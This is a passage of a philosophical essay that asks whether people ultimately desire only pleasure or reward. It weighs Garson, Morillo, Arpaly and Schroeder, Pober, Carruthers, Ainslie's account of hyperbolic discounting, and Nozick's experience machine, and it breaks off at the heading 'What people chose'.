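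An obvious problem for reinforcement hedonism is that some desires last a lifetime without being satisfied. A monk may want sex for its own sake and never have it, so the pleasure of having it can't sustain the desire. Garson answers that the monk enjoys imagining sex, and that this is enough to sustain it. The pleasure of imagining revenge also explains how someone can want it while knowing that taking it would probably be no fun. Similarly, some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may realise this.

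Revenge and L-DOPA are difficult cases for inferential hedonism, because the person expects little pleasure from getting what they want, but they don't refute it. Someone seeking revenge may hope to end the pain of humiliation, and inferential hedonism covers desires to avoid pain as well as desires for pleasure. Garson himself thinks that decisively refuting the theory would require a person who strongly wants something while believing it will give them no pleasure at all. He knows of no well-documented case, and reports that Berridge told him the same.

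Garson also describes a finding that would count against his own view. Let $C$ be some event in the brain. Reinforcement hedonism requires pleasure to be a cause of the stronger desire:

$$C \rightarrow \text{pleasure} \rightarrow \text{stronger desire}$$

But $C$ might cause pleasure and strengthen the desire separately, in which case the pleasure would not help maintain the desire. Some researchers think dopamine works like this. The two arrangements look the same in ordinary life, because pleasure and stronger desire occur together in both.

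Garson considers the evidence inconclusive, but it seems less favorable to his view than that. Cocaine users, for example, will choose infusions of the drug that are too weak to feel. He could reply that pleasure can be unconscious, or that choosing an infusion doesn't amount to having an ultimate desire for it. The problem with the first reply is that the more freely "pleasure" applies to processes that nobody feels, the closer it comes to meaning whatever strengthens desires. Garson also admits that he has no argument to rule out other ways of maintaining an ultimate desire. But if there are other ways, premise 2 is still in doubt, since some desires would then persist without pleasure maintaining them.

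### How pleasure could train a goal

Garson's more positive evidence comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, whose *hedonic interface theory* explains what pleasure and pain do. According to Dickinson, two systems control behaviour. One contains goals and beliefs about how to achieve them. The other contains reflexes, conditioned associations and habits, and responds to bodily conditions such as thirst, temperature and poisoning. The first system is so flexible that it can form goals that would harm the body. Pleasure and pain prevent much of this by adjusting the value of each goal.

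In one experiment, Dickinson let rats drink sugar water and made them nauseous several hours later. Their bodies had linked the drink with sickness, but the rats didn't know this, so they kept seeking the drink. When they tasted it again, they felt sick immediately and soon stopped wanting it. The nausea changed how much they valued sugar water, but we can explain their behavior without supposing that their goal had ever been pleasure or the avoidance of nausea.

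Dickinson's theory could also explain why rats that lacked sodium approached a cue for salt at once, but generally had to taste salt in that state before they would choose an action to get it. In this theory, the reflex system alone can make a rat approach a cue, but choosing an action requires a goal, and salt gains its new value as a goal only when the rat tastes it and finds it good.

None of this rules out inferential hedonism. The philosopher Chandra Sripada pointed out to Garson that an inferential hedonist can explain the sugar-water experiment just as easily, by saying that the rats wanted pleasure all along and learned that this drink no longer provided it. Garson agrees, and he thinks the experiment supports reinforcement hedonism only if there are independent reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

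### Why parents might simply care

Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson offer such a reason in *Unto Others* (1998). Their larger aim was to explain how concern for other members of a group could evolve, but Garson concentrates on the part about parents:

1. Parents typically care for their children, and they do so because of natural selection.
2. Selection could have produced this in two ways. A *direct parent* has an ultimate desire for the child to do well. A *hedonistic parent* has ultimate desires only about her own pleasure and pain, but looking after the child pleases her.
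3. Both kinds of parent could have arisen about equally easily, because both need only a mind with beliefs and desires.
4. Both kinds use about the same amount of energy. Wanting a child to eat burns no more calories than wanting to eat.
5. The direct parent is more reliable, because the hedonistic parent will stop caring for the child if she stops believing that it will please her.
6. Selection is therefore more likely to have produced direct parents.

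A parent with both kinds of ultimate desire counts as direct, since hedonism allows only one. The argument depends mostly on premise 5. When a baby cries at three in the morning, a direct parent gets up because the baby needs something. A hedonistic parent gets up only if she expects this to feel better than staying in bed, and on a bad night she may not expect it to.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that the hedonistic parent's belief might be too entrenched for any evidence to shift. Even on the worst night, she would still believe at some level that caring for her child would bring her pleasure, so she would get up as dependably as the direct parent. Garson replies that the hedonistic parent still has more parts that can fail. A mutation could prevent the entrenched belief from developing, and even a slight difference in reliability can matter over many generations.

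That is true only up to a point. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than about $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the effective number of breeding individuals. With 10,000 of them, the threshold is 0.005%. Selection could easily favour direct parents if Stich's entrenched belief failed in one parent in a hundred, but would have little effect if it failed in one in a million. Nobody knows how often such a belief would fail. Stich also observed that natural selection doesn't always produce the best available design.

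Sober and Wilson's argument therefore makes inferential hedonism less likely but does not refute it. The argument is about parents, not biologists, but this matters little because premise 2 is about everyone's pursuits. If even one parent ultimately wants her child to be well, then what keeps a pursuit going is not always what the person seeks.

The same argument doesn't work against reinforcement hedonism. Sober and Wilson can assume that direct and hedonistic parents use equal energy because these parents differ only in what they want. If something other than pleasure maintained people's desires, the brain would need different machinery, and nobody can say in advance how much energy that machinery would use.

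### Reward as the only thing we intrinsically desire

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo made probably the strongest modern case for the reduction in the early 1990s. She started from the fact that a rat will work hard just for the current from Olds and Milner's electrodes, so the brain events it sets off, or *reward events*, seem to be enough to sustain a pursuit. If food, praise and success at work sustain pursuits only by setting off the same events, then we intrinsically desire only the reward event and want everything else for its sake.

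Most people would deny that what they want is an event in their brains. Morillo could accept that they are sincere, because she distinguished the *focus* of a desire from its *anchor*. The focus of the biologist's desire is malaria, but its anchor is the reward event, which introspection may not reveal. This distinction makes Morillo's theory harder to dismiss than cruder versions of hedonism, which imply that people constantly think about their own pleasure.

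A critic might reply that the anchor is only a cause, like oxygen, which every pursuit also depends on. Morillo's answer rests on her account of pleasure. Peter Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, lists her among the philosophers who regard pleasure as a felt component of some experiences that is attractive in itself, which oxygen is not. The biologist may be able to say why she enjoys a clean result, but there seems to be nothing more to say about why she prefers pleasant experiences to unpleasant ones.

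But explanations can also end in something other than pleasure. If asked why she wants fewer children to die of malaria, the biologist would probably find the question just as odd, and would not feel that she had left out a fact about her own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism of hedonists who claim that pleasure "underlies" every other motive, such as wanting to preserve the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile. They have to explain "underlies" clearly enough for us to know what evidence would confirm their claim.

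The electrode evidence also supports Morillo's view less than it first appears to. It shows that stimulation can keep a rat pressing a lever, but not that the rat desires the stimulation. Morillo's view also requires that the event that keeps the rat pressing be the pleasure that is attractive in itself. If the current mainly produces wanting without much liking, as Berridge suspects, then what keeps the rat pressing is not that pleasure.

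### Desiring something by treating it as a reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder start from much the same neuroscience and reach the opposite conclusion. Their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014) argues that to have an intrinsic desire for P is "to constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" as a technical term for whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. Jeremy Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) describes it as learning driven by prediction errors, in which a reward larger than expected produces a positive learning signal.

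Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner steps towards him, he steps back to match, and she smiles. If her smile causes a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, then he wanted her to smile or, more likely, wanted the approval it showed. He still has this desire when he is asleep or thinking about something else. Schroeder compares such a standing desire to a light bulb connected to a switch. The thought or sight of her approval is the switch, and the learning signal is the light.

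Arpaly and Schroeder designed their theory partly to deal with Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If a desire were just a tendency to act, he would want the radios to be on, which seems wrong. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory he doesn't want this, because he tends to turn radios on without treating their being on as a reward.

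The theory implies that the biologist wants what she would say she wants. Her reward system responds to evidence that the parasite is dying, so she wants the parasite to die. The learning signal is part of what makes this a desire, but it isn't what she desires. To want the signal itself, she would need to be able to represent her own reward signals, and that representation would also have to trigger reward learning. Someone could have such a desire, but most people probably don't.

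Critics have questioned the theory's account of what a desire is about. In an earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argued that hunger serves a standing desire to keep certain bodily quantities, such as blood sugar, at their proper levels, which makes wanting food merely instrumental. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants to eat it for its own sake, not to regulate her blood sugar. If the mechanism behind hunger lets Schroeder say that the child's desire is ultimately for proper blood sugar, it isn't clear why Morillo can't say that it is ultimately for the reward event. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that the content of a desire comes from what the brain represents, and that the child's brain probably doesn't represent her reward events. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on an account of representation,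 which the facts about reward learning don't supply.

### Expected reward and received reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. They identify a desire with what a person finds rewarding when they get it, while he identifies it with what the person's reward system predicts will be rewarding.

Pober uses two invented characters to show the difference. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party out of politeness, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted something of the kind all along without knowing it, perhaps anything that tastes like chicken, while Homer didn't really want the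 Milky Way. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted it and was disappointed, and that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner. Marge's case is also a problem for Butler, because she enjoyed her first bite before she had any desire for frog legs.

The difference between the theories matters in practice for addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder think that an addict's reward system persistently overestimates how rewarding the drug will be. They infer that the addict's motivation is stronger than the desire behind it, and that the addict is therefore less to blame.

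| Case | Reward expected | Reward received | Desire, according to Arpaly and Schroeder | Desire, according to Pober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, before her first bite | None | High | Already wants that sort of taste | Doesn't want frog legs |
| Homer, before his first bite | High | Little or none | Doesn't want the Milky Way | Wants the Milky Way |
| Addict | More than the drug will give | Some | Wants the drug less than the behaviour suggests | Wants the drug as much as the behaviour suggests |

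Pober's main argument is that a desire is supposed to make someone try to get something, so it must be active before they get it. The response to received reward comes too late for that, but the prediction of reward comes early enough. In the monkey experiments, for example, dopamine neurons came to fire at a signal for juice instead of at the juice. Even in early trials, the neurons responded when the juice arrived, not when the monkeys drank it, which suggests that seeing juice was already a cue. On Pober's theory, a monkey wants juice if its reward system is ready to respond to signs that juice is coming.

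Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires aren't. Pober replies that the difference lies in what people should do with each state. Someone who believes tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if it rains, but someone who only wants it to be sunny has no reason to give up the desire and would do better to look for a way to change the weather.

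On Pober's theory, wanting something means expecting it to be rewarding, but this doesn't show that everyone wants things for the reward. The expectation isn't a belief, and Homer's watering mouth is a better sign of it than anything he would say about Milky Ways. "Reward" in this technical sense also doesn't have to be pleasant. The prediction works much like the value function of a learning program. Homer's reward system gives a high value to the chocolate bar, and he wants the chocolate bar itself.

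### Decisions that run on valence

Carruthers thinks hedonism has become harder to dismiss, because research on decisions gives pleasure and displeasure a much larger role than Butler or Sober and Wilson considered. When people choose without following an explicit rule, they imagine each option and respond to it with pleasure or displeasure. Psychologists call the pleasure or displeasure in a feeling its *valence*. Unless another goal interferes, people generally choose the option with the highest overall valence, which is how someone can weigh honey against bee stings. Carruthers even defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it.

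In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short account of his book, Carruthers explains how this leads to the new hedonism. Suppose a woman sees a stranger drowning. She imagines saving him, the thought has positive valence, and she jumps in. She seems to have acted because she expected to feel good if she saved him, or terrible if she did nothing. If all decisions work this way, altruism seems impossible.

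Carruthers accepts the claim about decisions but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the issue depends entirely on what valence is, and he considers three accounts of it, two in *Valence and Value* (2018) and the third in *On Valence* (2023).

| What valence is | What positive valence adds to the thought of the rescue | What the rescuer acts for, according to Carruthers |
|---|---|---|
| An intrinsic quality of experience | A good feeling | The good feeling |
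| A command about experience | "More of this!", where "this" is the experience | More of the experience |
| A representation of value | An impression that the rescue is good | The rescue |

The first two accounts lead to motivational hedonism because they make the rescuer's own experience the aim of her choice. On the third, which Carruthers defends, valence is rather like perception. The pleasant taste of a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, and the anticipated pleasure of the rescue is just the rescue seeming worth doing. The woman acts on how good the rescue seems, and needn't think about how she will feel. People can therefore have several kinds of ultimate motive, including genuine altruism and duty, according to the publisher's description of *Human Motives* (2023).

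His main argument for the third account is that valence carries information about what is good or bad for an animal's survival and reproduction. Eating when hungry feels good, and so do signs that other people like us. Nausea feels bad, and a person who gets violently sick after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. Valence guides decisions and learning because it carries this information. On several leading theories of mental representation, that is enough for valence to represent value.

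Carruthers also argues more specifically against the view that valence is a command. Commands to do something should appear in areas of the brain that plan movements or maintain goals, but researchers mostly find valence elsewhere, in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum. A command to have less of an experience should also make people look away from a horrible accident, yet many can't stop staring at it. The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, who defend the command view, object that some moods are unpleasant without being about anything. Carruthers answers that a depressed person finds the whole world flat, and that this flatness then seems bad.

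These arguments are weaker against the view that pleasure is an intrinsic quality. Sweetness indicates energy in food, but people also want sweetness itself and will buy calorie-free sweeteners to get it. Pleasure could likewise represent value and still be what someone wants. Carruthers's account allows for altruism, but it doesn't show that the woman in the river was an altruist.

Carruthers may also concede too much when he says that hedonism follows if valence is an intrinsic quality. The philosopher Moritz Schlick, whom the review of Schroeder's book counts among the better hedonists, held that people act on the pleasure they take *now* in the thought of an outcome, whether that outcome is selfish or unselfish. On his view, the woman jumps because the idea of a rescue pleases her now, but she isn't jumping to get pleasure. Carruthers's inference holds only if anticipated pleasure is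 part of her aim. Concluding that it is part of her aim because it drives her choice would assume premise 2.

Carruthers's account would also explain what is wrong with an electrode that gives pleasure. If pleasure represents something as good, the electrode would produce something like a hallucination, an impression of goodness when nothing good is present. But the standard of goodness would have to be more than biological fitness. Carruthers says the value that pleasure represents is ultimately adaptive value, so pleasure in rescuing an unrelated stranger may often misrepresent the rescue's value too. He can reply that people don't experience this value *as* fitness, and that an error about fitness wouldn't make the rescue selfish.

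### What evidence could decide

The most direct test of inferential hedonism would change only what people expect to feel. An experimenter could give volunteers a sham pill, tell them it will freeze their mood for an hour, and then give them a chance to help someone. If they want only to feel better, they should not help. Robert Cialdini and other psychologists ran experiments like this in the 1980s, with conflicting results. In some, people who sympathised with a victim helped less once they thought their mood was fixed, and in others they helped anyway. Even a clear result would be open to dispute, since a helper might still expect to feel proud the next day.

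Inferential hedonism shouldn't be accepted by default while the results are unclear. A reviewer of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concluded that, if a survey of the evidence by Stich and two colleagues is right, there is currently no empirical case for egoism, the wider view that all ultimate motives are self-interested. Egoism is a claim about every human motive, whereas its opponents need only say that some motives are selfish and some aren't.

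Testing reinforcement hedonism requires a different experiment, one that removes the pleasure of a pursuit but leaves the rest of the learning process intact. If the desire faded, pleasure was maintaining it. If it lasted, the experiment would have found the common cause that Garson says would undermine his view. Drugs that reduce liking might make this experiment possible for food. It would be far harder for friendship or research, where the pleasure is difficult to isolate and the desire may take years to fade.

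Brain research can also help decide between Arpaly and Schroeder's theory and Pober's by showing which states of the reward system start an action. It is less likely to settle their disagreement with Morillo, because both sides could agree on every step from the biologist's microscope to her reward signal and still disagree about which step she desires.

We can better tell what a person desires from what they do after learning that they only seemed to get it. Suppose the biologist celebrates a result in March and learns in June that a contaminated sample produced it. She has already had the pleasure, but she runs the experiment again. Morillo could say that she wants a sound result to stop the pain of the discovery, or that she expects more pleasure later from a drug that works. Either may be partly true. But the discovery hurts because she wanted the compound to kill the parasite, and feeling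 for three months that it had didn't give her what she wanted.

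## Why a reward seeker might need the long route

Premise 2 of the indirect-route argument implies that the biologist has spent twenty years studying malaria in order to get reward. She could have stayed at home and imagined winning a prize, so anyone who defends the premise has to explain why a reward seeker would do the research instead. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied impulsive choice since the 1970s, has developed the most detailed explanation. He holds that people can generate reward at will, but that taking it freely exhausts the appetite it depends on, so they need difficult projects to ration it.

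Ainslie starts close to the indirect-route argument that the scientist and the rat differ in efficiency rather than in kind. Ainslie (2017) defines reward as whatever makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur, and describes people as "creatures whose only job is to forage for reward". Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, adds that addictions and adaptive choices get their reward in the same way and differ only in its timing.

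### Reward that people make themselves

Behavioural psychologists have usually traced all reward to a short list of built-in ones, such as food, sex and relief from pain. On this view, money and praise are *secondary rewards*, which people value because they predict something on the list. Ainslie (2013) doubts that secondary rewards could keep people working through a career. In the laboratory, a secondary reward stops being rewarding once it no longer predicts anything. People also discount real discomfort very steeply. In experiments with unpleasant noise, students chose a short break from the noise now over a much longer one that would begin only tens of seconds later. At that rate, a benefit twenty years away is worth practically nothing today.

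Ainslie also cites a study in which people chose between winnings of 1 to 24 cents at delays of 2 to 64 seconds. They valued the delayed winnings less, even though they wouldn't receive any money until the session ended. The announcements of winnings apparently had a value of their own, like points in a video game.

He concludes that people produce much of their reward themselves, and calls this kind of reward *endogenous reward*. An outside event such as a win or a smile may prompt it, but the event doesn't have to predict food or anything else on the list. He compares endogenous reward to a paper currency, which keeps its value only if something prevents inflation.

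Appetite limits the supply of reward. Ainslie uses the word for curiosity, suspense and longing as well as hunger, and he distinguishes two ways of losing appetite. *Fatigue* passes with rest, so someone sick of solitaire after five games may want to play again the next day. *Habituation* is permanent, so a joke never regains its first effect once the listener knows the ending.

### Taking reward too early

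A patient person could simply wait until their appetite was at its best. Ainslie thinks that people find this hard because they discount future rewards along a hyperbola. Ainslie (2003), in *Uncertainty as Wealth*, gives the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. The learning programs described earlier discount *exponentially*, multiplying by the same factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

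To see the difference, suppose the choice is between a reward of 40 now and a reward of 100 three days later. Let $k$ be 1 per day and $\gamma$ be 0.9 per day.

| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 40 now worth | Hyperbolic: 100 now worth | Exponential: 40 now worth | Exponential: 100 now worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 65.6 |
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 72.9 |

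Ten days ahead, both choosers prefer to wait for the larger reward of 100. The exponential chooser never changes her mind, because the larger reward is always worth about 1.8 times as much to her as the smaller one. The hyperbolic chooser is indifferent one day before the smaller reward arrives, and after that she prefers the smaller reward.

Ainslie cites four kinds of evidence for hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolas fit people's and animals' choices better than exponential curves do. Both people and animals switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the smaller one gets close. Animals sometimes choose in advance to remove the smaller reward from their future options, as if they expected to give in. And both people and animals choose the larger reward more often when they make a series of such choices at once.

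Chan and Toyoizumi (2025) instead derive the reversals from a wish to avoid large disappointments, in a model where a delayed reward may never arrive. Don Ross, in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, objects that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight, and that animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing. If people take early rewards mainly because later ones might never arrive, they have little reason to hurry an endogenous reward such as a daydream, which carries no such risk. Ainslie's account therefore requires people to be impatient even when nothing is uncertain.

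He uses a simple model to show how impatience reduces reward. Appetite grows at a steady rate until the person consumes it, and each act of consumption yields a reward equal to half its height times its duration.

| Pattern | Times consumed | Height | Duration | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing on small distractions | 17 | 0.225 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Consuming as soon as the urge wins | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
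| Consuming after an enforced delay | 2 | 2.25 | 4.2 | 9.45 |

Waiting increases total reward because a longer wait makes each harvest more intense and longer. Doubling the wait roughly quadruples the reward from each harvest but only halves the number of harvests. These figures illustrate an assumption and do not come from measurements. In the model, waiting never becomes unpleasant, although Ainslie accepts that longing can turn into misery.

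### Why cheating spoils solitaire

Rules can delay a meal, but they don't work well on thoughts. People begin to consume a pleasure as soon as they look forward to it, and they can't decide not to think ahead. Ainslie's solution is to tie reward to events that are rare, distinct from other events and hard to predict, so that the person can neither produce them at will nor enjoy them fully in advance.

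His simplest example is solitaire, because winning leads to nothing else. A player begins with a slight interest in how the cards will fall. As she plays, good and bad turns give her small rewards and disappointments, and her interest grows. She can't create this interest on demand. If someone offered her a million dollars to care intensely about the next card, she would fail, though she might come to care about it after an hour of play.

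Suppose the player is one illegal move from winning. The win is close, so she overvalues it and is tempted to cheat. If she does, she gets a moment's satisfaction, but she also learns that she can win whenever she wants. She now expects to cheat again, so a bad card in the next game creates no suspense. She loses the interest she had built up over many honest games, which was what made winning rewarding. Players soon discover this, and Ainslie thinks it is what usually keeps them honest.

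Someone who cheats at a game is wireheading on a small scale, because she gets the satisfaction of winning without winning. According to Ainslie's theory, she does badly even if satisfaction is all she wants.

Few people can stay committed to a game as arbitrary as solitaire. Ainslie's extreme example is J. Henry Waugh, the lonely accountant in a Robert Coover novel who runs an imaginary baseball league with dice. When a rare throw requires him to kill his favourite player, the temptation to ignore it takes over his life. Projects with real consequences are easier to stay committed to, because people can't change the rules. The biologist can't simply decide that her compound has killed the parasite. Her work therefore rewards her both through the expected benefits of a drug and through the suspense and small victories along the way.

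She has to believe in the first kind to get the second. If she came to see malaria as a pretext for suspense, her results would matter no more to her than a daydream. Ainslie infers that people have a motive not to notice how much their projects reward them. This would explain why a reward seeker might sincerely deny being one. It also makes the theory hard to test by asking people, because both "I do it for the reward" and "I do it for the patients" would fit the theory.

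### Challenge, other people and unfinished work

The theory predicts that success becomes dull as it becomes certain. Children drop noughts and crosses for draughts, and later draughts for chess, as each game becomes predictable. A sports team that always wins bores its supporters, but losing on purpose would spoil the contest too, because obstacles help only if they seem necessary.

Ainslie considers other people the richest source of uncertain occasions for reward. A friend's reactions are hard to predict, and commitment to one partner or one set of parents makes what happens to those people stand out from what happens to strangers. He treats narcissists as a natural experiment, because they choose undemanding friends and tasks they are sure to succeed at, then complain of boredom and emptiness. This is suggestive, but narcissists differ from other people in many ways, and someone who wanted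 real friendship for its own sake would also be unhappy with such friends.

Unfinished projects should also hold people's interest better than finished ones. Ainslie thinks the most satisfying puzzles are those whose solutions reveal new puzzles. He would expect the biologist to feel flat after eradicating malaria unless her work had opened up another problem.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues ran probably the most relevant experiment in 2010. Students received a chocolate for handing in paperwork either nearby or fifteen minutes' walk away. When the distant site offered a different kind of chocolate, most students walked there, whichever kind it was, although students generally liked the two kinds equally. When both sites offered the same kind, most stayed idle. The walkers reported feeling happier. Ainslie takes this as evidence that a reason for acting has value in itself. But the result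 is also a problem for premise 2, because students who were simply after good feelings should have taken the walk without needing a different chocolate, unless they didn't know it would cheer them up.

In another experiment Ainslie cites, people enjoyed unexplained gifts more than gifts that were explained immediately, as the theory predicts. The theory also fits some odd everyday behavior, such as drivers hunting for the parking space closest to a gym where they will walk on a treadmill. None of this evidence measures appetite or shows that appetite limits reward in the way Ainslie describes. In 2003 he wrote that he claimed no experimental support for the model, "much less proof", and ten years later he still knew of no controlled research on whether people pay more for outcomes than they are objectively worth.

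### Why electrodes seem to escape

Many rats keep pressing a lever that stimulates their brains, though they should soon lose interest if taking reward freely exhausts appetite. Peter Shizgal notes in *On the neural computation of utility* that recent stimulation doesn't weaken the effect of more, and that rats will work hard for it without prior deprivation.

Ainslie answers that the stimulation gives very short-term reward. Its attraction falls steeply with delay, and animals often fail to start again after a break. An impatient chooser would overvalue a rapid series of brief rewards, much as smokers keep lighting cigarettes they hardly enjoy. This may explain why a rat presses again, but not why the stimulation still works as well after a thousand presses.

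Shizgal's account explains that point better. He proposes that the brain normally records a reward's kind, amount, timing and intensity. The current signals only the intensity and timing. In his words, the rat "knows that the lever delivers something valuable" but can't tell what. If so, the electrode bypasses part of the process by which a full stomach makes food less attractive.

Brain stimulation doesn't completely escape satiety. Some of Olds's rats slowed down over a day, and others pressed faster when hungry. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) reports that satiety reduced monkeys' self-stimulation in an area containing neurons that responded to food only during hunger. *Wireheading Done Right*, an online essay in favour of raising people's mood, claims that current in the nucleus accumbens bypasses tolerance and that the bliss doesn't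 seem to diminish. These claims go well beyond the evidence, since frequent pressing doesn't show how much pleasure an animal or a patient feels.

Even a partial escape limits Ainslie's theory. It suggests that appetite restricts some ways of getting reward, including imagination, but not reward itself. A reward seeker would then need the long route only as long as nobody could offer a better device.

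### The paradox of hedonism

Philosophers have noticed that pursuing pleasure directly tends to go badly. Henry Sidgwick named this the *paradox of hedonism* in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it made the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" rather than futile, because a sensible pleasure seeker has to put pleasure partly out of mind. John Stuart Mill came to a similar view after a breakdown in his youth, when the reforms he had lived for no longer attracted him. He warned, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so", and decided that people are happy only if they care about something other than their own happiness.

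Ainslie's theory offers an explanation for the paradox, since attending to a pleasure means consuming it early. The paradox is a claim about which ways of seeking pleasure work, unlike Butler's argument that pleasure requires a prior desire for something else. It therefore can't refute premise 2, since a shrewd reward seeker could take Mill's advice and throw herself into malaria research.

The philosopher Peter Railton described such a person in a 1984 paper. His *sophisticated hedonist* wants the happiest life available but doesn't usually aim at happiness when deciding what to do. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is hurting his game, and who wins more once he concentrates on the play itself. A sophisticated hedonist can be absorbed in a friend or a project in the same way. But he would change how he lives if he came to believe it no longer served his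 happiness.

That condition offers a way to test people's motives without relying on what they say about them, but it needs adjusting. If malaria research made the biologist miserable, she might leave even if she had always wanted the cure for its own sake. We would learn more by giving her the reward from another source and seeing whether she still wants the project.

### What she would do with a better device

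A hypothetical device could produce the pacing and surprise directly. It would build up her appetite, release reward at unpredictable moments and never become stale. She correctly believes that it would give her exactly as much reward over her lifetime as her research would. If nobody else would do the research after she stopped, would she still want to do it?

If she still prefers the project, premise 2 is false of her. She can get all of the project's reward from the device, so she must want something else from the project, presumably fewer deaths. If she has no preference between the two, or prefers the device because it is less work, that supports premise 2, since it suggests that the research was a means to reward, which the device now also provides.

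Her choice between the career and the device is informative only if they offer about the same reward. Suppose each yields 100 units. If she would keep the career even if it yielded only 95, she would be giving up 5 units for something other than her own reward. If the device offered 1,000 and she took it, this would show only that she doesn't value the research enough to give up 900 units. Many people who sincerely love their work might do the same.

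Her answer could mislead in other ways. She might say yes because she distrusts the device or can't imagine life without the laboratory. According to reinforcement hedonism, pleasure maintains her desire without being its object, so she could also say yes today and gradually lose interest once the research stopped pleasing her. Today's answer is still the one to use in judging what she wants now. Surveys about machines and pills give some idea of how people would respond to less carefully matched offers.

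A follower of Ainslie could reply that accepting the device would be like cheating at solitaire, because merely planning to accept it would make tomorrow's experiment matter less. Her refusal would protect the reward she is getting now, so reward would still have determined her choice. This may well be how such refusals come about. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that she turns down the device while believing it would reward her just as well, and that she would turn it down even if she had to give something up to do so. They keep premise 1, which is about the process that selects her choice, but give up the claim that reward is what she seeks.

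### Raising baseline mood

David Pearce wants to make people happier without requiring them to give up their projects. He proposes using genetic engineering to raise their *hedonic set-point*, the mood they tend to return to after good and bad events. Life would still have better and worse moments, but even the worse ones would feel good. He thinks this could leave most or all of a person's existing preferences in place. *Wireheading Done Right* supports a similar aim, using a mixture of psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods. It attributes the failure of drugs to two kinds of feedback: each dose has less effect than the last, and stopping brings on the opposite mood.

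Ainslie's theory gives some reason for doubt. He holds that satisfaction can't stay above a normal level for long, because it evolved to help people tell options apart, which didn't require higher levels. However, according to the essay, some people are lucky enough to enjoy life most of the time, so the normal level varies. No one knows whether it can be safely raised in other people.

Suppose it works, and the biologist's successes go from 8 to 58 on some mood scale while her idle evenings go from 3 to 53. She would probably carry on with her research. This wouldn't count against premise 2, because research would still feel 5 points better than idleness, so a pure reward seeker would carry on too.

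The proposal tests premise 2 only if the differences in her mood disappear. If her mood stayed at 58 whatever she did or thought, and she knew it, she would have no reason to work in the laboratory rather than stay on the sofa if she wanted only reward. She would still have a reason to work there if she wanted children not to die of malaria.

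## Whether people would take the direct route

A biologist who wanted only reward would have no reason to refuse a device that gave her more of it than her research does. No such device is available, but philosophers have been asking for fifty years whether people would use an imaginary one, and some have now run surveys to find out.

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described the most famous of these devices. The user floats in a tank while electrodes give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two years. While she is inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't have to stay out for their sake. Nozick thought people would refuse, and he gave three reasons:

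1. People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
2. They want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thought that someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor witty, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide".
3. The machine limits them to a world that other people made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

Nozick then imagined further machines to meet these complaints. A transformation machine would first turn the user into the person she wanted to be, and then she would plug in. A result machine would produce whatever results she would have produced in the world. The result machine suggests a way to test what the biologist wanted. If she would enter the experience machine as long as a result machine cured malaria in her place, then she wanted the cure and didn't mind who found it. Nozick was disturbed that such machines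 would live people's lives for them.

In a version from 1989, the user enters the machine for life, forgets entering it, and can have it add random events. A reward seeker of the kind Ainslie describes, who needs surprise to keep up her appetite, would therefore lose nothing by entering.

### The machine and the electrode

Both devices are direct routes. The electrode acts on the reward signal itself, while the machine falsifies the signal's inputs, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The electrode supplies only the signal, but the machine also supplies apparent achievements and friends.

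This makes refusing the machine more informative than refusing the electrode. Someone who cares only about her experiences might still refuse the electrode because she would find a life at the lever monotonous. She has no such reason to refuse the machine. But accepting the machine wouldn't show that she wants only reward, since she might want the experience of friendship and have no interest in the reward signal itself.

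A survey that Kelly Inglis published in 2021 is probably the closest to the case of the rat's lever. It described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure without any simulated world, and only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future. Respondents were judging humanity's future, though, and people might answer differently about spending an hour on the machine themselves.

### What people chose

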